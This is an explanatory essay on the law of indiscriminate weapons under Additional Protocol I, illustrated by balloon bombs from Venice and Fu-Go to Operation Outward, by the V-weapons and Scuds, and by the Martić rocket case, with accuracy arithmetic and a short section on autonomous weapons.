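# Weapons whose targeting depended on wind and chance, and the law of indiscriminate effects

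## What the law means by an indiscriminate weapon

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how armies may fight, including which weapons they may use. States have banned a few weapons by name, such as poison gas and blinding lasers, and left the rest to general principles. One of those principles prohibits indiscriminate weapons. A weapon is indiscriminate if, in normal or expected use, its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

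The principle matters most for weapons that do their harm after leaving the user's hands. A user can lose control of such a weapon in three ways. A bomb hung from a free balloon travels with the wind, so the people who release it have no control over where it goes. A moored mine stays where the navy put it, but the navy does not control which ship sets it off. A gas shell can hit the right trench at the right time, but the gunners do not control how far the gas spreads, and it can drift into the village behind. Some weapons can get out of the user's control in more than one of these ways. A mine that breaks its mooring drifts much as a balloon does, and it still explodes when a ship touches it.

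Greenwood's *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium* lists the early agreements on all three devices. The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 prohibited for five years the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons, and adopted a declaration against projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The 1907 conference restricted automatic contact mines. Each of these texts deals with one device. A treaty rule general enough to cover devices not yet invented came in 1977 with Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which sets out the modern rules on attacks.

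### Distinction and the military objective

The 1977 rules start from distinction, the duty under Article 48 of the Protocol to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Applying this duty requires a definition of at least one of these categories, and the drafters chose to define military objectives. The online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets this law, explains that an object must meet two conditions at once. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage.

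A warship is always a military objective by nature. A school is a civilian object, but it becomes a military objective if soldiers set up a mortar in the yard, and a civilian object again when they leave. An object's status depends more on its use than on what kind of thing it is, which the ICRC gives as the reason the drafters defined military objectives rather than civilian objects. Because status can change, losing control of a weapon is a legal problem as well as a practical one. A rifleman can judge his target when he fires, but someone who lays a mine in March has to be right about whatever passes it in June.

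Lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker could assess beforehand, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation. Firing blindly may be a violation even if the shot lands in an empty field.

### The three clauses of Article 51(4)

Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines them in three clauses.

Clause (a) covers an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, even if the weapon could have been aimed at one. Just Security's 2022 legal analysis, *The Prohibition on Indiscriminate Attacks*, gives Iraq's use of Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War as the textbook case. Iraqi crews could have aimed the missiles at military objectives but fired them blindly towards Israeli cities.

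Clause (b) covers an attack by a method (tactic) or means (weapon) of combat that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. The weapon itself can therefore make an attack indiscriminate. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future*, gives balloon-borne bombs as the example. Greenwood thinks Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles of the Second World War "probably fell into that category" too.

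Clause (c) covers a method or means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. It applies to gas because a gas shell may be aimed accurately, and so fall outside clause (b), but the attacker cannot control the gas once the shell bursts. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations gives chemical and biological weapons as its example of this clause, and Townley mentions the poisoning of foodstuffs. The clause does not require every effect to stay within the target. The limits it refers to are those in the Protocol's other rules, chiefly proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain.

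The mine fits these clauses awkwardly. Its layers know its position to the metre, but they have aimed it at a place, and the ship that arrives there might be a destroyer or a ferry. Whether that counts as directing a weapon at a military objective depends on what else they do. Townley points out that even a "dumb" landmine can have lawfully limited effects if its users mark the field and lay it as a barrier against an advancing enemy. Greenwood notes that the treaty versions of these rules apply to naval warfare only where it involves civilians on land. A lawyer judging a naval mine used against a merchant ship therefore has to rely on the older mine convention and on customary law, the rules that bind states, with or without a treaty, because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

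None of the three clauses makes an exception for necessity. The Protocol requires a commander to take *feasible* precautions to spare civilians, which leaves room for argument about what was possible at the time. But according to the ICRC (2020), the bans on indiscriminate attacks are absolute and not subject to feasibility. A commander whose only weapons cannot be aimed therefore cannot justify using them on the grounds that nothing better was available.

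### A bad weapon and a bad attack

Clause (a) covers indiscriminate attacks, meaning particular attacks that strike military objectives and civilians without distinction, whatever weapon the attacker uses. Clauses (b) and (c) can prohibit an indiscriminate weapon, one that inherently strikes without distinction, before anyone has fired it. Greenwood thinks very few weapons are so inaccurate that nobody could use them lawfully, and that misuse of a lawful weapon is a far more common offence.

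The two accusations also require different evidence. To show that an attack was indiscriminate, an investigator usually has to find out what the attacker was aiming at, and Townley observes that armies often classify that information. A lawyer can judge a weapon from its design and test results. The consequences differ too. A finding that the Scud launches were indiscriminate would affect the people who ordered them, while a finding that the Scud itself is indiscriminate would remove it from every arsenal.

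Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, meaning the use for which designers built it and for which an army intends to employ it. A single unlawful use can't be enough to condemn a weapon, since a soldier can fire even a rifle blindly into a crowd. But hardly any weapon would fail if one imaginable lawful use were enough to save it. Townley gives the example of a barracks in a desert with no civilians within miles, against which almost any weapon would be lawful. Even a balloon bomb could be used lawfully against a hostile fleet alone on the ocean, with a steady wind blowing towards it. The treaty wording supports the focus on normal use, because Article 51(4) refers to attacks "of a nature" to strike without distinction, and one freak case is little evidence of a weapon's nature.

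Experts still disagree about how much of a weapon's normal use must be lawful. Greenwood describes a similar argument over a related rule, the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. At a conference of experts in Lucerne, a British military lawyer proposed outlawing only weapons that "inevitably" broke the rule, and others answered that breaking it in "normal" use was enough. From state practice under that rule, Greenwood concludes that a weapon will probably escape a ban if somebody can plausibly point to a significant range of cases in which its use is lawful. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* gives a stricter test for indiscriminate weapons, under which users must be able to comply with the law "in all of the normal or expected circumstances".

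Suppose an army buys a rocket that its crews can aim well enough at a tank column on an open plain, but not at a command post in a town, and it plans to use the rocket against both. On the permissive reading, the plain is a significant range of cases, so the rocket is lawful, but launching it into the town is an indiscriminate attack. On the ICRC's wording, the town is part of the expected use, so the rocket is unlawful until the army removes towns from its doctrine. Both readings forbid the crew from firing into the town, but the permissive one relies on the commander to prevent it on the day, while the stricter one relies on the lawyer to prevent it before the purchase. A weakness of the strict reading is that the state buying the weapon also writes the description of its normal use.

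### Who applies the test

That lawyer's job comes from Article 36 of the Protocol, which obliges each party to carry out a weapon review, a legal check of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty applies during study, development, acquisition and adoption, so a careful state starts while the weapon is still being designed and checks again before it buys. A state that imports a finished weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurance.

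The reviewer has to determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances", so the reviewer can clear the weapon, reject it, or clear it with conditions. Most of a review's practical value comes from the conditions. A reviewer could clear the rocket above, for example, with a rule against firing it into towns. The reviewer does not have to foresee every possible misuse, because soldiers can misuse any weapon.

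Article 36 sets no procedure for reviewing weapons, creates no body to receive the results, and does not require states to publish them. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only around twenty states are publicly known to have a review procedure. The United States has not joined but has run reviews since 1974. Other states may review weapons without disclosing it, and outsiders cannot distinguish them from states that conduct no reviews. Townley quotes the military lawyer William Fenrick, who predicted that the law would split into a "hothouse law" for insiders who know the facts and the technology and another version for outside critics who do not. Fenrick was writing about combat, but his description fits weapon reviews at least as well.

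### The customary rule and the Nuclear Weapons opinion

The principle also binds states outside the Protocol. In 2005 the ICRC published a study of customary humanitarian law. Its Rule 71, quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, prohibits the use of weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". Another rule in the study, *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, repeats the three clauses of Article 51(4) and extends them to civil wars. The study is the ICRC's reading of what states do and accept, and a state can dispute it, but the International Court of Justice had already said much the same about indiscriminate weapons.

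In 1996 the court answered a question from the UN General Assembly about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges named distinction among the "cardinal principles" of humanitarian law and concluded from it that states must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". This rule restates clause (b), and the court treated it as binding on every state, whatever treaties the state had signed.

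The judges had difficulty applying this rule to nuclear weapons. Britain had argued that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or against troops in a thinly populated area, might kill few civilians. The judges neither accepted this argument nor felt able to rule it out. They found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law's requirements but said they could not conclude with certainty that every use would be unlawful. Their central finding was that using nuclear weapons would *generally* break the law, but that they could not say definitively whether it would in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. They split seven to seven on this finding, and it passed on the president's casting vote.

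Greenwood, who later became a judge of the same court, points out that in this opinion the court looked for a rule prohibiting the weapon and did not require one allowing it. A new weapon is therefore lawful until someone shows which prohibition it breaks. The opinion is advisory and not binding, but it suggests that the general principle is unlikely to remove weapons from use by itself.

### The American position

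The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so Article 51(4) does not bind it as a treaty. Successive administrations have still accepted the article's content, as Just Security documents. In 1985 the Joint Staff found the provisions on indiscriminate attacks "acceptable", as long as they were not read as outlawing harassing and interdicting fire. In 1992 the Pentagon told Congress that Iraq's Scud launches against cities were war crimes under customary law. Two years later the government told the International Court of Justice that indiscriminate attacks were unlawful, including attacks with weapons that "are not or cannot be directed at a military objective".

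The Defense Department's Law of War Manual is less complete. It covers inherently indiscriminate weapons and attacks that cause excessive civilian harm, but it does not expressly state the rule in clause (a), against attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. Just Security criticised the omission in 2022 as out of line with the government's own position, and the Navy's handbook does list all three clauses. The critique acknowledged that a reader could infer the missing rule from other sections, and the manual carries a disclaimer that it may not reflect the views of the US government as a whole. The omission looks more like bad drafting than disagreement with the rule. The latest edition dates from 31 July 2023, after the criticism, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). The announced changes concern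 the presumption that people and objects are civilian, and the precautions for verifying targets.

The manual's test for an inherently indiscriminate weapon matters more to someone reviewing a weapon. Townley quotes it from the 2015 edition: whether the weapon's use "is expected to be illegal in all circumstances". A weapon passes this test if its crew can comply in even one expected setting, whereas it fails under the ICRC's wording if the crew canncomply in even one normal setting. Because the manual's test covers only expected uses, an American reviewer can ignore far-fetched scenarios, so the balloon bomb might fail both tests. The rocket for plains and towns would easily pass the manual's.

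### Where autonomous weapons come in

The ICRC and the Pentagon define an autonomous weapon system in nearly the same words, as a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, and it strikes when the readings match its target profile, a general pattern representing, say, a type of military vehicle. This does not require artificial intelligence. Under the ICRC's definition, a mine is an unsophisticated autonomous weapon. As with a mine, the user of a modern system does not choose what sets it off, and if the system can travel, the user also gives up some control over where it goes.

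The limits of the definition are disputed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, and that the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review its directive on these weapons within 90 days. Under that directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it engages targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The article gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is no longer clear that a person selected those targets. The ICRC argues that some machine-learning weapons are indiscriminate because nobody can predict what they will do.

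A lawyer reviewing a new weapon has to ask first whether its users can aim it at all. If they can, the lawyer must ask how far it may stray before it no longer counts as aimed, and whether users can keep its effects within lawful limits after it hits the right place. If the weapon stays active after its users have gone, the lawyer must also ask what restrictions would make that tolerable. Diplomats have to decide whether restrictions will hold in practice or whether only a ban will work. With an autonomous weapon, the lawyer must also consider conditions that its tests did not cover, and diplomats must write limits for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

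## Deciding whether a weapon can be aimed: drifting balloons and Fu-Go

In July 1849 an Austrian army was besieging Venice, which had revolted against Austrian rule the year before. An artillery officer, Franz von Uchatius, proposed bombing the city from unmanned balloons. Airminded's *The first air bomb* (2009) reproduces a British newspaper's summary of Uchatius's letter about the attempt. Because the wind blew from the sea nine times out of ten, the crews had to inflate the balloons on a ship. On 15 July two balloons carrying shrapnel rose from a war steamer and drifted 3,500 fathoms (about 6.4 kilometres) towards Venice. They exploded after 23 minutes, exactly when Uchatius had calculated.

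Uchatius could adjust the ship's position upwind of the city and set the timer to suit the wind's speed. After launch, the balloons' accuracy depended on the wind staying the same. The letter's figures imply a wind of about 4.6 metres per second. If it had strengthened by one metre per second, the balloons would have overshot by 1.4 kilometres. If it had swung by ten degrees, they would have exploded about 1.1 kilometres to one side. A bomb that far off course might still land in a large city, but nobody could have used it to hit a barracks and miss the houses around it.

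In other accounts, the wind did change. An eyewitness quoted by Time saw some balloons explode in midair or fall into the water, while a sudden southeast wind blew others over the city and onto the besieging Austrians. Uchatius claimed in his letter that there was "extreme terror" among the inhabitants, but this witness remembered Venetians clapping, loudest when a bomb burst over the Austrians. According to HistoryNet, the raid caused at least one explosion inside the city.

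The number of balloons is uncertain. Uchatius mentioned two, History Today's *Bombs over Venice* gives about twenty, and an Austrian veteran cited in Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928) remembered 200, nearly all of which fell into the sea. Some of these accounts may describe different launches. The balloons made little difference to the siege, as Austrian guns had fired more than 60,000 projectiles into Venice in May alone.

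### Why the ban of 1899 ran for five years

Russia put balloons on the agenda of the Hague conference of 1899. The resulting declaration forbade the parties to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". It lasted five years and applied only in wars between parties.

Holls, a member of the American delegation, records in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900) that a sub-committee first voted to ban the practice permanently. The full committee then cut the ban to five years on the motion of Captain Crozier, the American military delegate.

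In an official report quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), Crozier objected that nobody could use balloons "with any accuracy". They might therefore injure people "entirely disconnected from any conflict which may be in process", which would bring the attacker no practical advantage. But he also expected the technology to improve, and he did not want to ban accurate balloons before they had been developed.

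Other delegates had different reasons. The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael objected to "infernal machines which seem to fall from the sky" and foresaw balloons dropping gas on troops. He thought such attacks resembled treachery because nobody could guard against them. That objection would apply equally to an accurate bomber. General Mounier of France thought that better balloons might become "a practical and lawful means of waging war", so he wanted a time limit.

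Royse argues that governments gave up the free balloon because it was useless to them. The same conference refused to restrict artillery, powders or high explosives, and Crozier told the delegates that they had done so to protect "efficacy". By 1899 several inventors were close to powered flight, and the American government had put $50,000 into Samuel Langley's flying machine. Royse suspects that Crozier asked for a time limit partly because of this progress.

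Royse is probably right about the governments' motives, but Crozier's reasoning is still sound. He objected to bombs that their users could not direct at the enemy, not to aerial bombing itself. Article 51(4) later turned the same objection into a general rule.

### The renewal of 1907

The ban expired in September 1905. By the time Belgium proposed renewing it at the second Hague conference in 1907, engineers had built airships that a crew could steer, and the argument from inaccuracy was much weaker. A press cable from that August, preserved in Papers Past's *The Peace Convention*, reported that thirty states supported renewal, five opposed it (including France and Russia), and nine abstained. Germany would agree only if every other state did.

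According to the Lieber Institute, 27 of the 44 states adopted the new declaration. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not adopt it. France, then the leading air power, proposed a different rule. The conference extended the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to bombardment "by any means whatsoever", which put airships under the same rule as any other gun platform.

The 1907 declaration was to last until the close of a third peace conference. The First World War prevented that conference, and nobody has convened it since, so the declaration has never expired, but it has never restrained anyone either. It stops binding its parties once a non-party joins the war, and none of the Axis powers was a party during the Second World War. The US War Department announced in 1942 that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". The Pentagon's current Law of War Manual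 lists it among documents "of Mainly Historical Value". Because Japan was not a party, it broke no treaty on balloons when it began bombing North America with them in 1944, and any legal objection had to rest on general principles.

### How Fu-Go worked

Japan developed the Fu-Go balloon bomb in reprisal for the Doolittle Raid, the American bombing of Tokyo in April 1942. In winter the jet stream, a band of fast wind at roughly the height where airliners now fly, blows from Japan across the Pacific. A hydrogen balloon released into it could travel more than 6,000 miles to North America without an engine or crew.

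Keeping the balloon at that height for several days was difficult. At night the hydrogen cooled and contracted, and the balloon sank. By day the sun warmed the gas, and the balloon rose and could burst. Japanese engineers fitted a valve that let out gas when the pressure grew too high, and a barometer-controlled device that dropped sandbags whenever the balloon sank too low, so that it climbed back into the fast wind. They loaded enough sand to last roughly as long as the crossing, and when it ran out, the device released the bombs.

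The moment of release therefore depended on how long the balloon had been flying and how often it had sunk. Nothing on board measured its position. If the wind was slow, the bombs fell into the ocean, and if it was fast, they could fall a thousand miles inland. By choosing the season and waiting for a suitable day, the launch crews had some influence over whether a balloon reached the continent but almost none over where it came down there.

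### Arrivals, finds and deaths

Japan launched the first balloons on 3 November 1944, and two days later an American patrol boat found one floating off California. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs* reports some 9,000 launches over five months. Perhaps 1,000 balloons reached North America, but people reported only about 285. Bunk gives nearly 10,000 launches and around 300 landings in the United States.

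The two sources differ more on landings than on launches, probably because their landing figures measure different things. A figure near 300 fits the number of balloons found, while 1,000 is an estimate that includes balloons lost in forests and mountains. By the museum's numbers, about one balloon in nine reached the continent and one in 32 was reported. People found balloons from the Aleutian Islands to northern Mexico and as far east as Michigan.

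Each balloon carried two incendiaries and a 33-pound antipersonnel bomb, according to Bunk. The incendiaries were meant to start forest fires, but they arrived in winter, when conditions were poor for large fires. The only deaths came on 5 May 1945, after the launches had stopped, when a group on a church outing in southern Oregon found an unexploded balloon bomb. It killed a pregnant woman and five Sunday school students. American Heritage's *The Fu-go Project* describes the stone monument at the site, near Bly, where a retired Japanese scientist, Sakyo Adachi, laid a wreath in 1976.

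### Attacking without seeing the results

A gun crew can correct its aim if an observer reports where the last shell landed. The Japanese had no observers in Oregon, so they depended on American newspapers for news of their balloons. Two press reports appeared in early January 1945. After that, according to WW2 Days' *Japanese Balloon Bombs Over U.S. West Coast*, American and Canadian censors enforced a news blackout, partly to prevent panic and partly to keep the results from Japan. EBSCO reports that American newspapers cooperated and suppressed almost all the news.

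Japanese propaganda claimed that the balloons had started major fires and killed or injured 500 Americans, but the people in charge of them had no evidence of this and concluded that the weapon had failed. They stopped the launches in April, when the jet stream was weakening and hydrogen was running out. They learned only after the war that some balloons had crossed the Pacific.

The balloons could not have been aimed even without the blackout, because they had nothing on board to steer with. If Tokyo had received a complete list of landing points every week, the engineers could have changed the amount of sand so that fewer balloons came down in the sea, but they still could not have sent the next one to a shipyard rather than a school.

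### What the odds look like

The numbers show how little control the launch crews had. Assume that landing points have no relation to targets, and that military objectives cover 0.1% of the land. The percentage is invented for the sake of the arithmetic. Each balloon that arrives then has one chance in 1,000 of landing on a military objective:

expected hits = 1,000 arrivals × 0.001 = 1

The other 999 balloons come down somewhere else. Even the single hit is uncertain, since the chance that all 1,000 balloons miss is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Japan would have to launch 9,000 balloons for one expected hit.

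Whether a weapon can be aimed depends on whether choosing a target makes hitting it more likely. A low hit rate alone does not prove that a weapon cannot be aimed, because a gun firing at a small target also misses most of the time. Suppose a depot takes up one ten-thousandth of a district and a gun crew lands one shell in twenty on it. Shells scattered at random over the district would hit the depot once in 10,000 shots, so aiming makes a hit 500 times as likely. In the balloon example, the chance of hitting a military objective equals the share of land that such objectives cover, so the launch crew has not improved the odds.

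A reviewer can test whether a weapon can be aimed by asking what its crew would do differently if ordered to attack another target. A gun crew would turn the gun, but a Fu-Go crew told to attack a different shipyard on the American coast would have had nothing useful to change.

Whether the balloons could be aimed also depends on what counts as a target. Legally, each forest has to qualify as a military objective in its own right. A stand of timber that supplies an aircraft factory might qualify, but most of the wilderness where the balloons landed would not. If every forest qualified, about a third of the arriving balloons would have been hits, because forests cover roughly a third of the United States.

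### Operation Outward

Britain had been attacking Germany with free balloons for more than two years before the first Fu-Go launch, and it had a better argument about its targets. During the Battle of Britain, a storm tore loose some of the barrage balloons that the British tethered on steel cables to obstruct enemy aircraft. The trailing cables caught on power lines in Denmark, Sweden and Finland and caused power cuts. This gave the British the idea for Operation Outward, in which they released surplus weather balloons trailing wires to short-circuit the German grid. Other balloons carried incendiaries to set fire to forests and farmland.

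Ghost Grey's *Operation Outward* counts 99,142 balloons launched between March 1942 and September 1944, each costing 35 shillings. It lists 45,599 with wires and 55,343 with incendiaries, which is 1,800 more than the total, so one of the figures must be wrong. About 300 people, most of them women, ran the launches.

Outward's greatest success came on 12 July 1942, when a balloon's wire touched a 110,000-volt line near Leipzig. A switch at the Böhlen power station tripped too slowly, and the station burned down. Ghost Grey puts the damage at £1 million, against a cost of £220,000 for the whole operation. A postwar study of German records, cited in Fraser's *Britain's Bomber Balloon Attacks Against Nazi Germany*, put the total damage from Outward at £1.5 million or more. If both estimates are roughly right, a single balloon may have caused most of the recorded damage.

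The wire balloons had a plausible military purpose, since a power line that feeds war industry can be a military objective. They were also much more likely to hit their targets than Fu-Go, because a wire drags across a long strip of country, whereas a bomb falls on one spot. To use invented distances again, a wire dragged for twenty kilometres across power lines ten kilometres apart would touch about two of them. The example shows why the British could expect to hit power lines regularly without aiming at any particular one.

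The purpose does not settle the legal question, because the rule requires a *specific* military objective. The British could not choose whether a balloon hit a power line to an aircraft factory or one to a hospital. They could not even keep the balloons over Germany. Many landed in neutral Sweden and Switzerland, and one blew back and cut off the electricity in Ipswich. In Sweden a balloon shorted out a railway's electrical system and made two trains collide. Ghost Grey dates the collision to February 1944 and Fraser to 19 September, but February is more likely, since the last launches took place on 4 September. The British restricted launches to daylight and gave the Royal Air Force two hours' notice, but these precautions protected their own aircraft, not people on the ground.

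Outward is hard to defend on the ground that the whole German grid was one military objective, so that any power line would do. That stretches the definition a long way, because the same lines served homes and hospitals, and it doesn't justify the balloons that drifted into Sweden or the incendiary balloons, whose targets were as vague as Fu-Go's. In a Lieber Institute article, the Air Force lawyer Ted Richard suggests that Outward could be classed as indiscriminate along with Fu-Go, and says that attacking indiscriminately was its purpose. His claim about purpose is too harsh on the wire balloons, which the British designed to damage a particular kind of target. But under today's rule his classification is probably right for both kinds of balloon, because a good reason for attacking power lines does not give the attacker any control over which line the wire touches.

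### The legal verdict

Nobody appears to have stood trial for either the Japanese or the British balloons. Japan had executed some of the airmen it captured after the Doolittle Raid, and the Allies tried the Japanese officials responsible for the airmen's trial. They did not try the people who launched balloons in reprisal for the raid. A prosecutor who brought charges over Fu-Go would have had to explain how it differed from Britain's launch of 99,142 balloons.

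The clearest official verdict came three decades later, in US Air Force Pamphlet 110-31, a guide to the law of armed conflict in air operations issued in November 1976. Its chapter on aerial weapons defines indiscriminate weapons as those that their users cannot control, through design or function, and so cannot direct at military objectives "with any degree of certainty". Its examples are Germany's V-1 flying bomb and Japan's incendiary balloons, which it describes as having no guidance systems. The pamphlet calls both "incapable of being aimed specifically at military objectives".

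The pamphlet appeared a year before Additional Protocol I, so it could not have been applying Article 51(4). It treats the rule as part of existing law but gives thin support for it. It says that both weapons "were regarded as unlawful" without saying by whom, and its notes cite a specific discussion of the V-1 but no such discussion of the balloons. The chapter also omits Outward, an Allied weapon with the same defect.

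The verdict applies to the weapons "as deployed", and the chapter explains that a weapon's ability to discriminate usually depends more on its use than on its design. For new weapons, the first question in the pamphlet is whether the weapon can be delivered accurately to the target. Questions about excessive civilian harm and uncontrollable effects follow. This order suits Fu-Go, because an estimate of the civilian harm from one balloon would have had to cover most of a continent.

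### Balloons that release by location

Ukraine has revived the attack balloon in its war with Russia. The Lieber Institute reports that in 2025 Ukraine used balloons against Russian oil refineries and against other targets in Moscow and Ryazan. Some carried bombs about the size of an 82-millimetre mortar round, and in December balloons carried attack drones as far as Moscow. The balloons that Russia recovered apparently had no steering. A Russian news agency called them weapons "intended for terror".

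Unlike the Fu-Go balloons, these carry satellite positioning and tracking devices, which in theory allow the operators to release a bomb at a chosen place. The wind still determines whether a balloon passes over the refinery, but the operators can hold the bomb back if it misses. They can also choose a different refinery by changing the release point, which a Fu-Go crew could not do. This could make the weapon aimable, provided that the release works as intended and that balloons that never reach a target do not drop their bombs. The case would be stronger if the balloon released a drone that steers itself. Richard does not declare the Ukrainian balloons lawful or unlawful.

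Russia and Ukraine are not parties to the 1907 declaration, but the United States and China are, and have not formally withdrawn. The declaration could therefore apply for the first time in a war between only those two countries, although China's view of treaties from before the communist era is uncertain. It bans dropping bombs from balloons and does not mention accuracy, so it would forbid even accurate balloon bombing. Richard wants the United States to withdraw so that it can use the new balloons without a legal dispute.

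## Deciding how much inaccuracy is too much: V-weapons and unguided rockets

Fu-Go was an easy case because its crews could not aim it at all. Crews can aim most weapons, though some only poorly, and Article 51(4) gives no figure for how much inaccuracy is too much. A reviewer needs a way to measure inaccuracy before setting a limit.

### Measuring the scatter

If a crew fires the same gun at the same point many times, the shells land scattered around it. This scatter is called dispersion, and gunners usually express it as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the shots fall. If the scatter is circular and follows a bell curve in every direction, the CEP also determines the chance of landing within any other distance r:

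chance of landing within r = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

When r equals the CEP, the chance is one half, by definition. At twice the CEP, one shot in sixteen lands farther out.

If a crew fires a weapon with a CEP of 1 km at a target with a radius of 200 metres, roughly the size of a large factory, r/CEP is 0.2, its square is 0.04, and the chance of a hit is 1 − 2^(−0.04), or about 2.7%. The crew would need 25 shots for an even chance of hitting the factory at least once. The table also covers two weapons with smaller CEPs and two other targets.

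| CEP | Building, 30 m radius | Factory, 200 m radius | Naval port, 1.5 km radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.06% | 2.7% | 79% |
| 200 m | 1.5% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 50 m | 22% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The weapon in the top row hits the port with about four shots in five and the building with about one in 1,600. A lawyer could reasonably say that its crew can direct it at the port but not at the building.

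Real weapons usually do worse than the formula predicts. The formula assumes the shots centre on the target, but a faulty instrument or misjudged wind can shift the whole pattern to one side, an error called bias. It also leaves out weapons that break down on the way.

### The V-1 and V-2

Germany's V-1 was an early cruise missile, a pilotless jet aircraft guided by an autopilot. Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)* (2018), reconstructed its accuracy from British wartime records. Germany launched 10,386 V-1s against Britain, almost all of them at London. More than a quarter failed early, British defences destroyed 3,986, and 2,420 hit the London civil defence region, which had the same area as a circle with a radius of 24.4 km.

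Evans and Delaney estimate a CEP of 12.5 km, assuming that the Germans aimed at Tower Bridge. That figure covers only the missiles that reached the region, so it overstates the weapon's accuracy. The impacts centred on Dulwich, 5.6 km south of the bridge. German crews might have corrected this bias if they had known about it, and the British government worked hard to keep the impact points secret, much as American censors did with Fu-Go.

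With a CEP of 12.5 km, a V-1 had about one chance in 5,600 of landing within 200 metres of its aim point. If the Germans had aimed all 2,420 V-1s that reached London at a single factory, they could have expected less than half a hit. The V-1 was accurate enough against the city as a whole. The County of London, the crowded inner core, made up 16% of the region's area but received 40% of the hits. Evans and Delaney conclude that precision hardly matters when the target is a large city and the attacker's purpose is terror.

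The V-2 was a ballistic rocket, much faster than the V-1 and impossible to intercept. Of 1,403 launched against Britain, 1,054 landed on British soil, and about half of those, 517, hit the London region. About two-thirds of the V-1s that neither failed early nor were stopped by the defences hit the region, so the V-2 was probably less accurate, although the counts are not strictly comparable. V-1s killed 6,184 people in Britain, and V-2s killed more than 2,500 in London, or roughly five for every rocket that hit the region.

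V-1 crews, unlike Fu-Go crews, could adjust their weapon to attack a different city. The 1976 US Air Force pamphlet described the V-1's guidance as extremely primitive and concluded that nobody could aim the missile specifically at military objectives, which is consistent with the figures. Greenwood's use of "probably" for both V-weapons seems cautious if the intended target was smaller than a city.

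The ICRC's *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (2020) explains that Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attacker to treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target. Without that rule, an army could make any weapon look accurate by defining a larger target. The rule now prevents an attacker from arguing that a V-1 aimed at London was aimed at all the city's docks, barracks and ministries. One V-1 did hit Wellington Barracks, where it killed 121 people in the Guards Chapel.

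### The Scud attacks of 1991

The textbook case against Iraq's Scud launches assumes that the crews could have aimed at military objectives. Whether they could depends on the objective's size. With a CEP of 2 km, a figure chosen only for illustration, a Scud aimed at an air base of 1.5 km radius would hit it about one time in three, but one aimed at a headquarters of 200 metres radius would hit it about one time in 145.

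On those figures, Iraq could have used the missile lawfully against an isolated air base, but launching it at a city was an indiscriminate attack whatever the crew intended. If the crew fired without aiming at a specific military target, the attack violated clause (a) of Article 51(4). If they were trying to hit a headquarters downtown, it violated clause (b), because they used a weapon they could not direct at that target.

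### Martić: rockets fired at Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations created to try crimes from the wars of the 1990s, weighed evidence of this kind in two cases. On 1 May 1995 Croatia attacked Western Slavonia, which belonged to a breakaway Serb republic. The ICTY trial chamber (2007) found that the republic's president, Milan Martić, responded by ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb on 2 and 3 May. The rockets hit streets in the city centre, a school, the national theatre and a children's hospital. They killed seven people and injured at least 214.

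The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 km. Each rocket released 288 bomblets 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, which scattered over about two hectares. Each bomblet held 420 steel pellets that could kill at ten metres. The Serb forces fired from 47 to 51 km away, at the limit of the rocket's range, where its dispersion was about 1,000 metres in any direction.

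The defence argued that Zagreb contained military targets. A Serb army report had named the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport as targets. Of these, the rockets hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. The judges called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon and held that the presence of military targets was irrelevant, because the weapon's characteristics and the firing range made it "incapable of hitting specific targets".

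The trial judges did not say what share of the rockets would fall within the 1,000 metres, so the figure is not a CEP. The ministry complex measured 300 by 400 metres, about the same area as the factory in the table. If half the rockets landed within 1,000 metres of the aim point, a rocket aimed at the ministry had a 2.7% chance of hitting it. If 99% did, the CEP was about 390 metres and the chance rises to 17%. The judges' conclusion holds either way, because at least five rockets in six would have missed the ministry and dropped their bomblets on the surrounding city.

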